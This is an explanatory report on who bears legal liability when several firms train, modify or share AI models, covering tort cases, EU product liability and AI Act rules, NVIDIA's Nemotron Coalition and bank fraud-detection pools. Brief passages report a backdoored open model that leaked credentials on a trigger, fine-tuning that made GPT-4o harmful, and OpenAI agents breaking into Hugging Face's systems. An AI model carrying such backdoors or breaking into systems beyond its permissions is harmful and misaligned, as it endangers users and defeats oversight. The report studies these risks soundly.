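
Like the hunters, the five banks are a small group, the importer can sue all of them, and each knows more about its own labels than the importer does. But both hunters had been careless, so if only Bank E mishandled its labels, the importer has no claim against the other four under Summers. The importer would do better to argue that all five banks sent updates without checking their labels. A bank whose labels were correct could still clear itself, but only by disclosing its files, and many members joined on the condition that they would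 never have to do so.

Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on the pills her mother had taken, but about 200 companies had made the drug and she could not tell which had made those pills. The California Supreme Court declined to apply Summers v. Tice, because the company responsible might not have been among the defendants. It held instead that if Sindell sued companies with a substantial share of the market, each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), the court confirmed that this liability is several, meaning that no company has to pay another's share.

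A bank's share of the training data is a worse basis for dividing damages than market share was for DES. The drug companies made DES to the same formula, so each company's pills were about equally dangerous. Over many lawsuits, a company with a tenth of the market would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had caused. Banks' records are not interchangeable. If Bank E supplied a fifth of the records and all of the wrong labels, it would pay 20% of the damages, and the four banks with correct labels would pay the other 80%. More lawsuits would not even this out, because they would all concern the same labels.

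Hall v. du Pont (1972) concerned 13 children injured by blasting caps (small detonators) in 12 separate accidents. The children did not know who had made the caps, so they sued six manufacturers, which made up nearly the whole American industry, and their trade association for failing to put warnings on the caps. A federal court in New York let the case go ahead. It held that the children could try to prove that the companies had jointly controlled the risk, for example by following a common safety standard and leaving some safety work to the association. If the children also showed that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not made them.

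Hall fits the five banks best. The judge, Jack Weinstein, thought the approach might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers but not for one with countless small ones. The banks and their coordinator also control the risk jointly, since they agree on a data format, quality thresholds and whether to keep the updates. The importer could argue that all five banks were careless in deciding to train without checking anyone's labels. This argument would be weaker if the banks had agreed on a sensible check and Bank E had secretly skipped it.

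Hall is also a weaker authority than the other two cases, because it was a trial court's ruling on whether a lawsuit could proceed. In Sindell, the California court refused to extend Hall's reasoning to DES, partly because the drug had so many manufacturers and partly because the government closely regulated drug safety. Banks could raise the second objection too, since their supervisors set rules for testing models.

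The victims in all three cases had bodily injuries. American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so the importer's claim against Bank E could fail before the court considered causation. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes relaxing this limit when a general-purpose AI model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much like a person who commits a serious wrong. That would help a customer whose bank's AI agent stole from them, but probably not the importer, because wrongly freezing an account looks more like an ordinary clerical mistake.

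Ramakrishnan also wants courts to let some claims reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness, if the model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. This would bring negligence closer to strict liability. Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence as the main rule for such models, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

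### The EU's new rules on defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the cut-off as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

Since the directive covers bodily injury, hospitals illustrate it better than banks. Suppose five hospitals train a model to read scans, and Hospital E's labels are wrong. The company that coordinates the training sells the model under its own name. At Hospital B, the model misses a patient's tumour, so treatment starts too late.

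The patient can sue the company as the manufacturer, even if the patient doesn't know that Hospital E exists. Software is a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to the explanatory recitals that open the directive. A manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault and the defect came from a component that someone else made.

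Hospital B is harder to sue under these rules because they do not cover services as such. But anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the five hospitals had built the model together without a vendor, the patient could argue that all of them were manufacturers, including those whose labels had no errors.

It is less clear whether the patient can sue Hospital E for supplying bad data. The maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the whole product defective, and a component can be intangible. The recitals give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that counts as a component. A supply of labelled scans sounds similar but may not count, because a trained model can run without its training data and the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. Hospital E would have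 a defence if it had never placed anything on the market, or if the defect came from the company's instructions for labelling scans.

### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

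This could give a patient access to the coordinator's files, but the company can disclose only what it has. If it deleted the members' updates, or if secure aggregation prevented it from ever seeing them, it has not withheld anything. The recitals partly address this by allowing a court to presume a defect if a product cannot keep the logs that other laws require. The directive also places the duty to disclose on the defendant, so a patient who sues only the company would need national rules on third parties to obtain Hospital E's files.

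Courts may have to decide whether disclosure includes analysing saved updates. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft law lets courts order new documents that compile or organise existing information. Finland's draft does not require creating new material. Calculating a forensic score for each hospital would probably go beyond compiling, so even a Danish court might not order the company to do it.

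The patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if technical difficulties make the defect or the link excessively hard to prove, the court must presume it once the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulties and do not require the patient to explain how the model works. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

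These presumptions concern only whether the model's defect caused the patient's injury. They therefore do little to help the company recover its money from Hospital E. For that, the company would still need to show that Hospital E's labels caused the defect, using the sort of evidence that comes from saved updates or retraining.

Later patients may find it easier to prove a defect. According to the recitals, a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The hospitals all run copies of the same model, so a successful claim by a patient at Hospital B could help a patient at Hospital C.

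### Several liable firms

If the company and Hospital E are both liable, the patient can collect the full compensation from either. Whichever pays can seek to recover money from the other under national law. The two can agree on who bears the cost in the end, but no contract can reduce what they owe the patient. Sabotage by an outsider doesn't reduce that amount either, so the company would still owe all of it if a hacker had planted the wrong labels in Hospital E's files.

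Under a special rule in the directive, a manufacturer that has agreed not to seek recourse from a small company that supplied a software component must keep that promise. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

A patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A pool may therefore have to keep its saved updates for a decade or more for them to be useful in recourse claims.

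A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Before researchers described subliminal learning in 2025, this defence might have excused a company whose model had inherited a hidden trait from another model's harmless-looking text. The company would now find it harder to claim that nobody knew of the danger, though it could still argue that no available test would have found the trait. Member states may drop this defence under certain conditions, and Finland's draft does not include it.

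### Changing someone else's model

A firm counts as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law may define which changes are substantial. Where it does not, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. A firm that turned a general language model into a tool for recommending drug doses could well meet both conditions.

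The firm escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This rule makes sense for a van with a new engine and its original brakes, but it is hard to apply to a neural network because fine-tuning can change every weight, and training on one subject can alter a model's answers on others. The original maker also has a defence if the defect probably arose after it released the model. Both sides would therefore want to know how the base model answers the same request. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity.

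The recitals treat updates and continuous learning like other modifications. If retraining changes a model substantially, the modified version counts as a new product from that moment. A hospital model that went on sale in 2024 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update in 2027.

### Why most victims of a fraud model are left out

The directive lets people claim compensation for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used for such purposes. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The recitals state that purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability.

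If the importer is a company, it therefore has no claim under the directive. A self-employed importer who lost a customer because of the frozen account would have no claim either, because lost income counts only if it results from one of the listed kinds of damage, such as an injury that keeps someone from working. A person who became clinically depressed after losing access to their savings might have a claim, but they would first have to show that the model had a safety defect, and a mistaken fraud alert isn't obviously one.

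This leaves out most of the harm a shared fraud model is likely to do, such as blocking legitimate payments or missing a theft. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap for AI agents that handle money. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses.

Injured customers can still rely on their contracts and on national law, which the directive leaves in place. National laws differ on purely financial loss, which France's general rule on fault can cover but Germany's main negligence provision does not. People whose personal data the banks mishandled may also have a claim under data protection law, which can make several firms jointly liable.

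### Countries that have not adopted the rules

Each of the 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, because it does not apply directly. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reviewed their progress in August and found that most were still far from ready.

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
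| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament has since passed a new product liability law (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, October 2026), which will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

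An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there would have to sue under existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The patient might also be able to sue the state for its delay.

Even the countries that are on time may apply the rules differently. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would let a court presume a defect or a causal link when the claimant has less difficulty proving it than the directive's wording requires. A patient there might have an easier case than a patient elsewhere with the same injury from the same model. It is uncertain whether the directive allows the less demanding wording.

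### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made claims based on fault easier to bring. Under certain conditions, a court could have presumed that a defendant's fault had influenced what an AI system did, and it could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. National law would have decided which losses to compensate, so the directive could have helped the importer in a country that compensates financial loss. The importer would still have had to establish that someone was at fault.

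The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued over the withdrawal in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and gave the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

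Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, and that the Greens and Socialists were calling for still more regulation. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The disagreement does not strictly follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, is among those who see gaps in the law, and has criticised how the Commission enforces the Act.

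The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability because it sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, but the fines do not compensate the people they hurt. The new product liability rules will treat software that injures someone much like an exploding charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The stronger argument for another law is that those rules do little for people who lose only money, and they let a developer defend itself by proving that it had not yet placed a model on the market or put it into service. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act to cover testing and development, an issue that became more pressing in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

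### California's AB 316 and the US Senate

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers most of the parties to a shared model. The coordinator develops it, a firm that fine-tunes it modifies it, and Bank B uses it. Bank E's position is less certain if it only supplied records, but in federated learning it also trains the model, which looks more like developing it.

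AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, so the importer must still have a valid claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. If a model misbehaved in a way that nobody had trained it to, the coordinator could not defend itself by blaming the model, but it could argue that a reasonable developer would not have expected the behaviour. Bank B could still blame Bank E's labels if it had some evidence about them.

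In September 2026, several US senators from both parties proposed that makers and users of advanced AI models face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. They were calling for legislation, so no one can sue under the proposal itself. It was also aimed mainly at dangerous misuse, which differs greatly from an honest labelling mistake shared by five banks.

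## Who answers for an open model that several firms build and others modify?

In the European Union, the company that releases an open model under its own name usually answers to regulators for it, even if another company's data made it misbehave. A firm that downloads and fine-tunes the model rarely takes over that responsibility, although a little fine-tuning can greatly change the model's behaviour. The licence can protect the model's makers from compensation claims by firms that download it, but it doesn't bind an injured person who never accepted its terms.

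### The Nemotron Coalition

NVIDIA launched the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026 with eight AI companies: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Some are rivals with their own models, which NVIDIA expects them to keep developing while they help with the shared one.

NVIDIA and Mistral develop the base model together and train it on NVIDIA's cloud service. The other members contribute mainly to post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant and shapes much of its behavior. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is expected to supply test data and requirements drawn from real use. LangChain brings expertise in AI agents that use tools, and Thinking Machines Lab is to collaborate on data. Bad training data at this stage could directly affect how the model responds to users. If the test set is bad, the builders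 might release a faulty model because it passed.

On 1 December, NVIDIA announced that new cybersecurity partners had joined the coalition and that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in the new family, would come out in early 2027. The coalition's arrangements for dealing with failures are therefore still untested.

Outsiders may struggle even to list the contributors. The March announcement named eight companies, but the product page showed twelve logos in August. NVIDIA acknowledges that none of its press releases had mentioned the extra four (H Company, Naver, Nous and Prime Intellect).

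The March announcement contains nothing about who would answer for a failure of the model. It describes what members "may contribute", and NVIDIA has since confirmed that these contributions are not binding commitments. The only liability it mentions is for products that arrive late or not at all, which NVIDIA does not accept. The members may well have private contracts promising that their data are clean, but a firm that downloads the model cannot rely on contracts it has not seen.

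NVIDIA has been clearer about what it expects of those firms. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes guidance that NVIDIA and Microsoft published together in October. The companies warn that a firm running an open-weight model on its own computers may have to provide safety controls that the developer would otherwise provide. Scovetta (2026) introduced the guidance on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, as a set of shared risk categories, tests and controls.

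This advice is sensible, since NVIDIA cannot monitor a model on someone else's computers. But it comes from suppliers and concerns what their customers should do, and it doesn't settle who should pay if the weights were already faulty when the customer downloaded them.

### Who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission interprets this definition. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

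If one company builds a model for another, the provider is the company that places it on the market. Hosting the weights does not make a site the provider. The provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the members' contracts and the facts of the case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

NVIDIA will probably be the provider of Nemotron 4, which it is developing with Mistral and plans to release under one of its own product names. If Mistral also released the base model under its own name, Mistral would be the provider of that version. Treating the consortium as the provider would make more sense if its members had set up a joint company, because a loose coalition has no bank account from which to pay a fine.

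This rule gives the regulator one company to deal with, without anyone having to trace the fault first. If a member's data caused the fault, NVIDIA would still have to meet its own duties, so it has good reason to inspect what members send and to secure a contractual right to recover its costs. The member has no duties to the Commission as a provider. Rivals could try to exploit this by making a company with little money their coordinator. The Commission can disregard such an arrangement because it judges each case on its facts, but that also makes the answer harder to predict.

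Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Nemotron 4 will have to comply from its release.

The European Commission's advice on responsibility inside a provider, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), covers four roles that a provider must assign under the code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the management works. These roles concern systemic risks, which the Act associates with the most capable models. If Nemotron 4 were in that group and NVIDIA followed the code, NVIDIA would have to assign these roles internally, but the code would not divide responsibility between NVIDIA and the other members.

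### The one-third rule

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, describes this as a case-by-case judgement about whether the modification has changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes that a change is significant if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this is only an "indicative criterion".

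Suppose a base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold for a modifier is then 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, uses 55 billion weights per token. If the base model did the same, its original training would have covered about nine trillion tokens.

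Now suppose a firm fine-tunes this model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or three million tokens in all. That takes

$$6 \times (5.5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3 \times 10^{6}) \approx 10^{18}$$

operations, a millionth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would need about three trillion tokens. Yet about 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

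If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example would still need about 33,000 times as much computation to reach it.

Even a firm whose changes cross the threshold must document only those changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

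### Small changes with large effects

Recent tests on Nemotron models show that the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behavior changes. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Bolt originally declined only 8% of requests to sort job candidates by religion, immigration status or age. After further training that used little computing power, it declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. It also resisted 93% of decoy instructions, which attackers use to waste its computing time, up from 47%.

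Scale sells this kind of training and built some of the tests itself, so the figures may overstate how well the training works. They also show models becoming more careful, not less. But if a little training can make a model much more careful, there is little reason to expect making it less careful to take more.

Harmful changes can be cheap too. Markovic reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's login credentials. An attacker who published such a model would fall far below the one-third threshold.

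The rule also gives odd results when the original model is very large. If the base model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier could use almost 10²⁵ without crossing the threshold, which is three times the computation that produced the base model in the earlier example. Small changes can also add up. If five firms modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original computation, their changes together use as much computation as the original training, but no firm has crossed the threshold.

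There is still a reasonable case for the rule. A firm can calculate how much computation it will use before it starts modifying a model, but it may not know how the model's behavior will change until it has finished. The Commission also wanted most developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy paperwork. And because a model's general abilities usually take a lot of training to improve, computation is a better guide to them than to its behavior.

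The underlying test is whether the change is significant, so the Commission could in principle count a small modification that removed the safeguards from a very capable model. But its FAQ states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. A firm that read this would reasonably think it could not become a provider if it used less than that.

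### Duties on those who build and use products

Defenders of the rule can reply that a firm that modifies a model without taking on a model provider's duties may still have duties for the product it builds. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an open model into a tool for ranking job applicants. The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the firm must test the tool and manage its risks, however little computation the fine-tuning took. An employer that uses the tool must supervise it. Not all of these rules apply yet.

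The table sets out the position once they do, assuming that NVIDIA releases the base model and nobody crosses the one-third line.

| Party | Provider of the model? | Other duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition member that supplied data | No | None for supplying the data |
| NVIDIA | Yes | None if it only releases the model |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model and publishes the weights | No | Few, if it builds no product |
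| Firm that turns those weights into a hiring tool | No | Those of a high-risk system's provider |
| Employer that uses the tool | No | Those of a high-risk system's user |

The reply works well for the hiring tool, but less well for a firm that only publishes modified weights. That firm may have weakened the model's safety training or planted a backdoor, and it is often the only party that knows what changed. The maker of the hiring tool must then answer for a model with changes it may be unable to discover. Ordinary chatbots have a similar gap, because they are usually not high-risk and their makers therefore have few testing duties under the Act.

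Partnership on AI (2024) proposed spreading responsibility for open models among those who train them, adapt them, host them and build products with them. The AI Alliance, an industry group, also wants rules to consider everyone involved, partly because it thinks making developers "micromanage" what others do with their models goes against the principles of open source.

The Alliance is right that NVIDIA cannot supervise every downloader. It also accepts that developers might be asked to deal with risks they are uniquely placed to reduce. Contamination in the base model is a clear example. By the same reasoning, a firm that publishes modified weights should at least have to state what it changed and what data it used. The Act already requires this from modifiers above the one-third line, and it would cost a small firm much less than a provider's full duties.

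### What an open licence disclaims

NVIDIA releases its newer Nemotron models, such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that allows commercial use and doesn't restrict how people use the model's outputs. Like other permissive licences, OpenMDW provides the model "as is", with no promise that it is free of defects, and excludes the suppliers' liability for damage.

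Suppose the hiring tool unlawfully rejects an applicant because of a fault in the base model. The applicant sues the employer, which recovers the money from the software firm under their contract. The software firm then seeks the money from NVIDIA, but its claim will probably fail because the firm accepted the licence when it used the model. National law may make exceptions, for example for deliberate harm.

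The licence doesn't stop the applicant from suing NVIDIA, because the applicant never agreed to it. They would still need a legal ground, and the EU's product liability rules do not cover discrimination by itself. Those rules could apply if the model were part of a medical product and injured a patient, whatever the licence said.

However, a disclaimer can undo a fair division of the loss among the firms. In the earlier example of a data supplier, a base-model builder and a firm that fine-tunes, each party's fault added 30 to the damage, and the Shapley value gave shares of 55, 25 and 10. If the victim collects all 90 from the last firm, and licences bar that firm from recovering anything from the other two, it pays nine times its share. The usual justification is that the firm received the model for free and could have tested it first. This is convincing for a visible flaw, but not for a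 backdoor that ordinary tests would miss.

A licence can also shift regulatory duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another firm builds the model into a product there anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider. Orrick expects developers to consider adding licence terms on modifications, for example to obtain information about how modified models perform. Such terms would help developers track modified versions, but a permissive licence such as OpenMDW does not require downloaders to report back.

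### The exceptions for open source

The AI Act exempts providers of many open models from some duties. These providers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A model qualifies only if its provider publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use, and does not charge for it. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model. OpenMDW seems to meet the licence conditions, even though the Open Source Initiative, which keeps the best-known list of open-source licences, has not approved it. A few Nemotron models that NVIDIA allows only for non-commercial use would probably not qualify.

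These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The base model in the example used 3 × 10²⁴, so it could be exempt.

Without the exemption for open models, a firm building on one would be entitled to learn where the training data came from and how the developer selected them. Inspecting the weights does not reveal which company supplied a faulty label, although the exemption is justified on the grounds that anyone can inspect an open model. NVIDIA publishes training recipes and much of its data, which is more than the exemption requires. Other developers may rely on the exemption and publish less.

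The Product Liability Directive has a narrower exception, for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA could use this exception, and no court has settled the point under the new rules. The directive's recitals treat supply as commercial if the supplier charges a price or, in many cases, takes personal data in return. A free download of the weights may involve neither. But NVIDIA develops these models as part of its business and sells a packaged way to run them, which requires a software licence listed at $4,500 a year per processor.

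NVIDIA would also find it hard to argue that fine-tuning was an unforeseen modification. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) promotes the models as a foundation that organisations can customise with their own data.

### Records that get lost along the way

A firm at the end of a chain of modified models needs to know what each earlier firm did and on what terms. If each firm passes on complete records four times out of five, the chance that the records are still complete after four handovers is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

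Even the original developer's documentation can be incomplete. Of six Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models that NVIDIA discusses, only Nemotron 3.5 Lightning comes with the text of its licence. The others only link to another website, where the terms could change without any trace in the model's own files. NVIDIA's pages list three different licences for Nemotron Parse, which reads documents. The published descriptions of three other models include broken links to training data.

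A fine-tuned model can be subject to more than one set of terms. NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, which filters harmful text and images, by modifying Google's Gemma. Anyone who uses it must follow both the OpenMDW license and Google's terms, which include a list of prohibited uses. A firm that modified the model again and passed on only the OpenMDW text would leave its customers unaware of Google's terms.

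Developers may have to destroy some of the evidence of why a model failed. NVIDIA lets other developers train on several of its largest text collections, but either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The developer must then delete every copy within 14 days and certify the deletion. If a customer complained a year later, the developer could no longer check what the suspect documents contained or retrain its model on the collection with them removed.

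A test of descent can identify a model's likely parent, but the parent's evaluation records are often poor, and the test cannot recover results that never existed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes for such models, and most met none.

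NVIDIA and Microsoft advise firms to check a model's origin before testing its behaviour. A cryptographic signature can show that a file matches the one the developer published, and if there is no signature, the firm should record this as an unresolved risk. Checking the signature protects against tampering after release, but not against a coalition member's contaminated data going into the model before NVIDIA signed it.

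## Who answers when banks share a fraud-detection model?

A bank that freezes an account answers to its customer and its supervisor for that decision, even if it relied on a fraud score from a model trained on other banks' records. The bank may have a claim against the vendor, or against the bank whose records were wrong, but to win, it would have to prove that claim using facts about data it has never seen. Much of the loss therefore tends to stay with the bank or its customer.

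### How Falcon divides the work

FICO's Falcon, the longest-running shared fraud model, dates from 1992. Almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent then, and a small group of banks pooled their records under HNC Software, which FICO bought ten years later. A bank that wants to use Falcon must also contribute data to it, according to Machine Learning Times, and FICO receives about 20 billion records a month. Every bank, large or small, gets the same model, including any faults in it.

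Falcon scores each transaction, and the bank decides what to do with the score. FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* gives "If Falcon score > 950, block card" as a typical rule. Banks can add exceptions. FICO tested one for high spenders because they accounted for about 75% of the value of wrongly declined payments. A bank can also run its own models on the same platform. A payment that scores 940 might therefore go through at one bank and be declined at another, and Bank B cannot truthfully tell the importer that the model froze the account.

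Where a bank sets its threshold depends on which mistakes it has to pay for. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, L the bank's loss if it lets a fraud through, and c its cost if it blocks a good payment. Blocking is cheaper for the bank when

$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

Say the importer wants to send €20,000 abroad. If the bank must refund a fraud in full, and a wrongly blocked payment costs it €200 in staff time and lost fees, it loses least by blocking any payment with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. A wrongful block would also cost the importer €3,000. If the bank had to cover that loss too, its threshold would rise to 14%.

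Many European banks do not refund most of this fraud. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to official figures that Alexandra Maniati of the European Banking Federation cites in International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026). A bank that bore only 15% of the €20,000 would have a threshold of about 6%. Maniati objects that the law puts most of the financial responsibility on banks, although scams usually start elsewhere, such as in social media advertisements. Making banks refund more also gives them a reason to freeze more honest customers, unless they must pay for those mistakes too.

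### When honest banks label fraud differently

The five banks could contaminate their model without anyone making a clerical error, because banks don't agree on what counts as fraud.

FICO labels a card transaction as fraud if the cardholder has formally certified it as fraudulent. A suspicious charge that the bank writes off without this certification does not get the label. Cardholders are less likely to certify small frauds, so these often go unlabelled. Payments that Falcon blocks can also enter the training data as frauds. Machine Learning Times calls this "almost a circular process", but adds that customers correct it by getting legitimate payments approved. That is plausible for a shopper whose card is declined at the till, but a small firm might instead pay its supplier from an account at another bank. Its blocked payment would then help train the next version of the model to treat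 such payments as fraud.

Suppose each of the five banks has 2,000 transfers abroad by small firms, of which 10 are fraudulent. Banks A to D each label only the six frauds that their customers certify. Bank E labels all 10, plus 190 good payments that it blocked and heard no more about. The pool then contains 224 transfers labelled as fraud out of 10,000, or 2.2%, when the true rate is 0.5%. If the model had no other information, a bank with a 1% threshold would block every such transfer. If all five banks had used the stricter definition, the recorded rate would have been 0.3%, which is too low but would not have led a bank to freeze the importer's account.

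Scams make the disagreement worse. Chris Banks (2026) points out in *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* that victims moved the money themselves in more than 80% of scams in the first half of 2026. One bank may record such a payment as fraud and another as authorised by the customer. FICO now has a separate scam score, which detects 24 times as many scams made from a customer's usual device as the standard fraud score does. But a vendor can train separate scores well only if banks record scams and fraud separately.

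PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) describes how X9, an American financial standards body, is trying to fix this. The Federal Reserve published a voluntary scheme for classifying payment fraud in 2020, so progress has been slow.

Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. FICO tests its models on transactions held back from training, which is good practice, but Bank E's held-back records would be labeled the same way as its training records, so a model that repeated the mistake would score well. Comparing the banks works better, since Bank E labels 10% of these transfers as fraud and the others label 0.3%. FICO can make such comparisons because it holds all the banks' records. It sells a benchmarking service that, according to FICO's *Falcon Intelligence Network*, can show whether data quality is affecting detection. An unusual rate doesn't prove an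 error, but the coordinator can use it to decide which bank to ask.

### Newer pools

Singapore's trial also brings records together in one place. In May, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026), the country's central bank and bank supervisor, announced that it was providing a secure environment for training and testing scam-detection models on five banks' historical transactions. Only the bank that supplied an account number can identify it, because the others see a scrambled version. Everyone must delete the data when the trial ends.

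Deleting the data is sensible for an experiment on past payments, but in a live system it would remove the records needed to retrain the model without Bank E. According to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026), the study planned for early 2027 is meant to produce a blueprint for an industry-wide system. Its designers will have to decide how long to keep these records and who runs the system. If the Authority runs it, it will be supervising banks' use of a model that it helped to build.

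Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework makes a bank or telephone company pay phishing victims if it neglected its anti-scam duties, as Singapore Law Watch's *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S’pore on the rise* explains. The framework would not help a customer whose bank blocked an honest payment.

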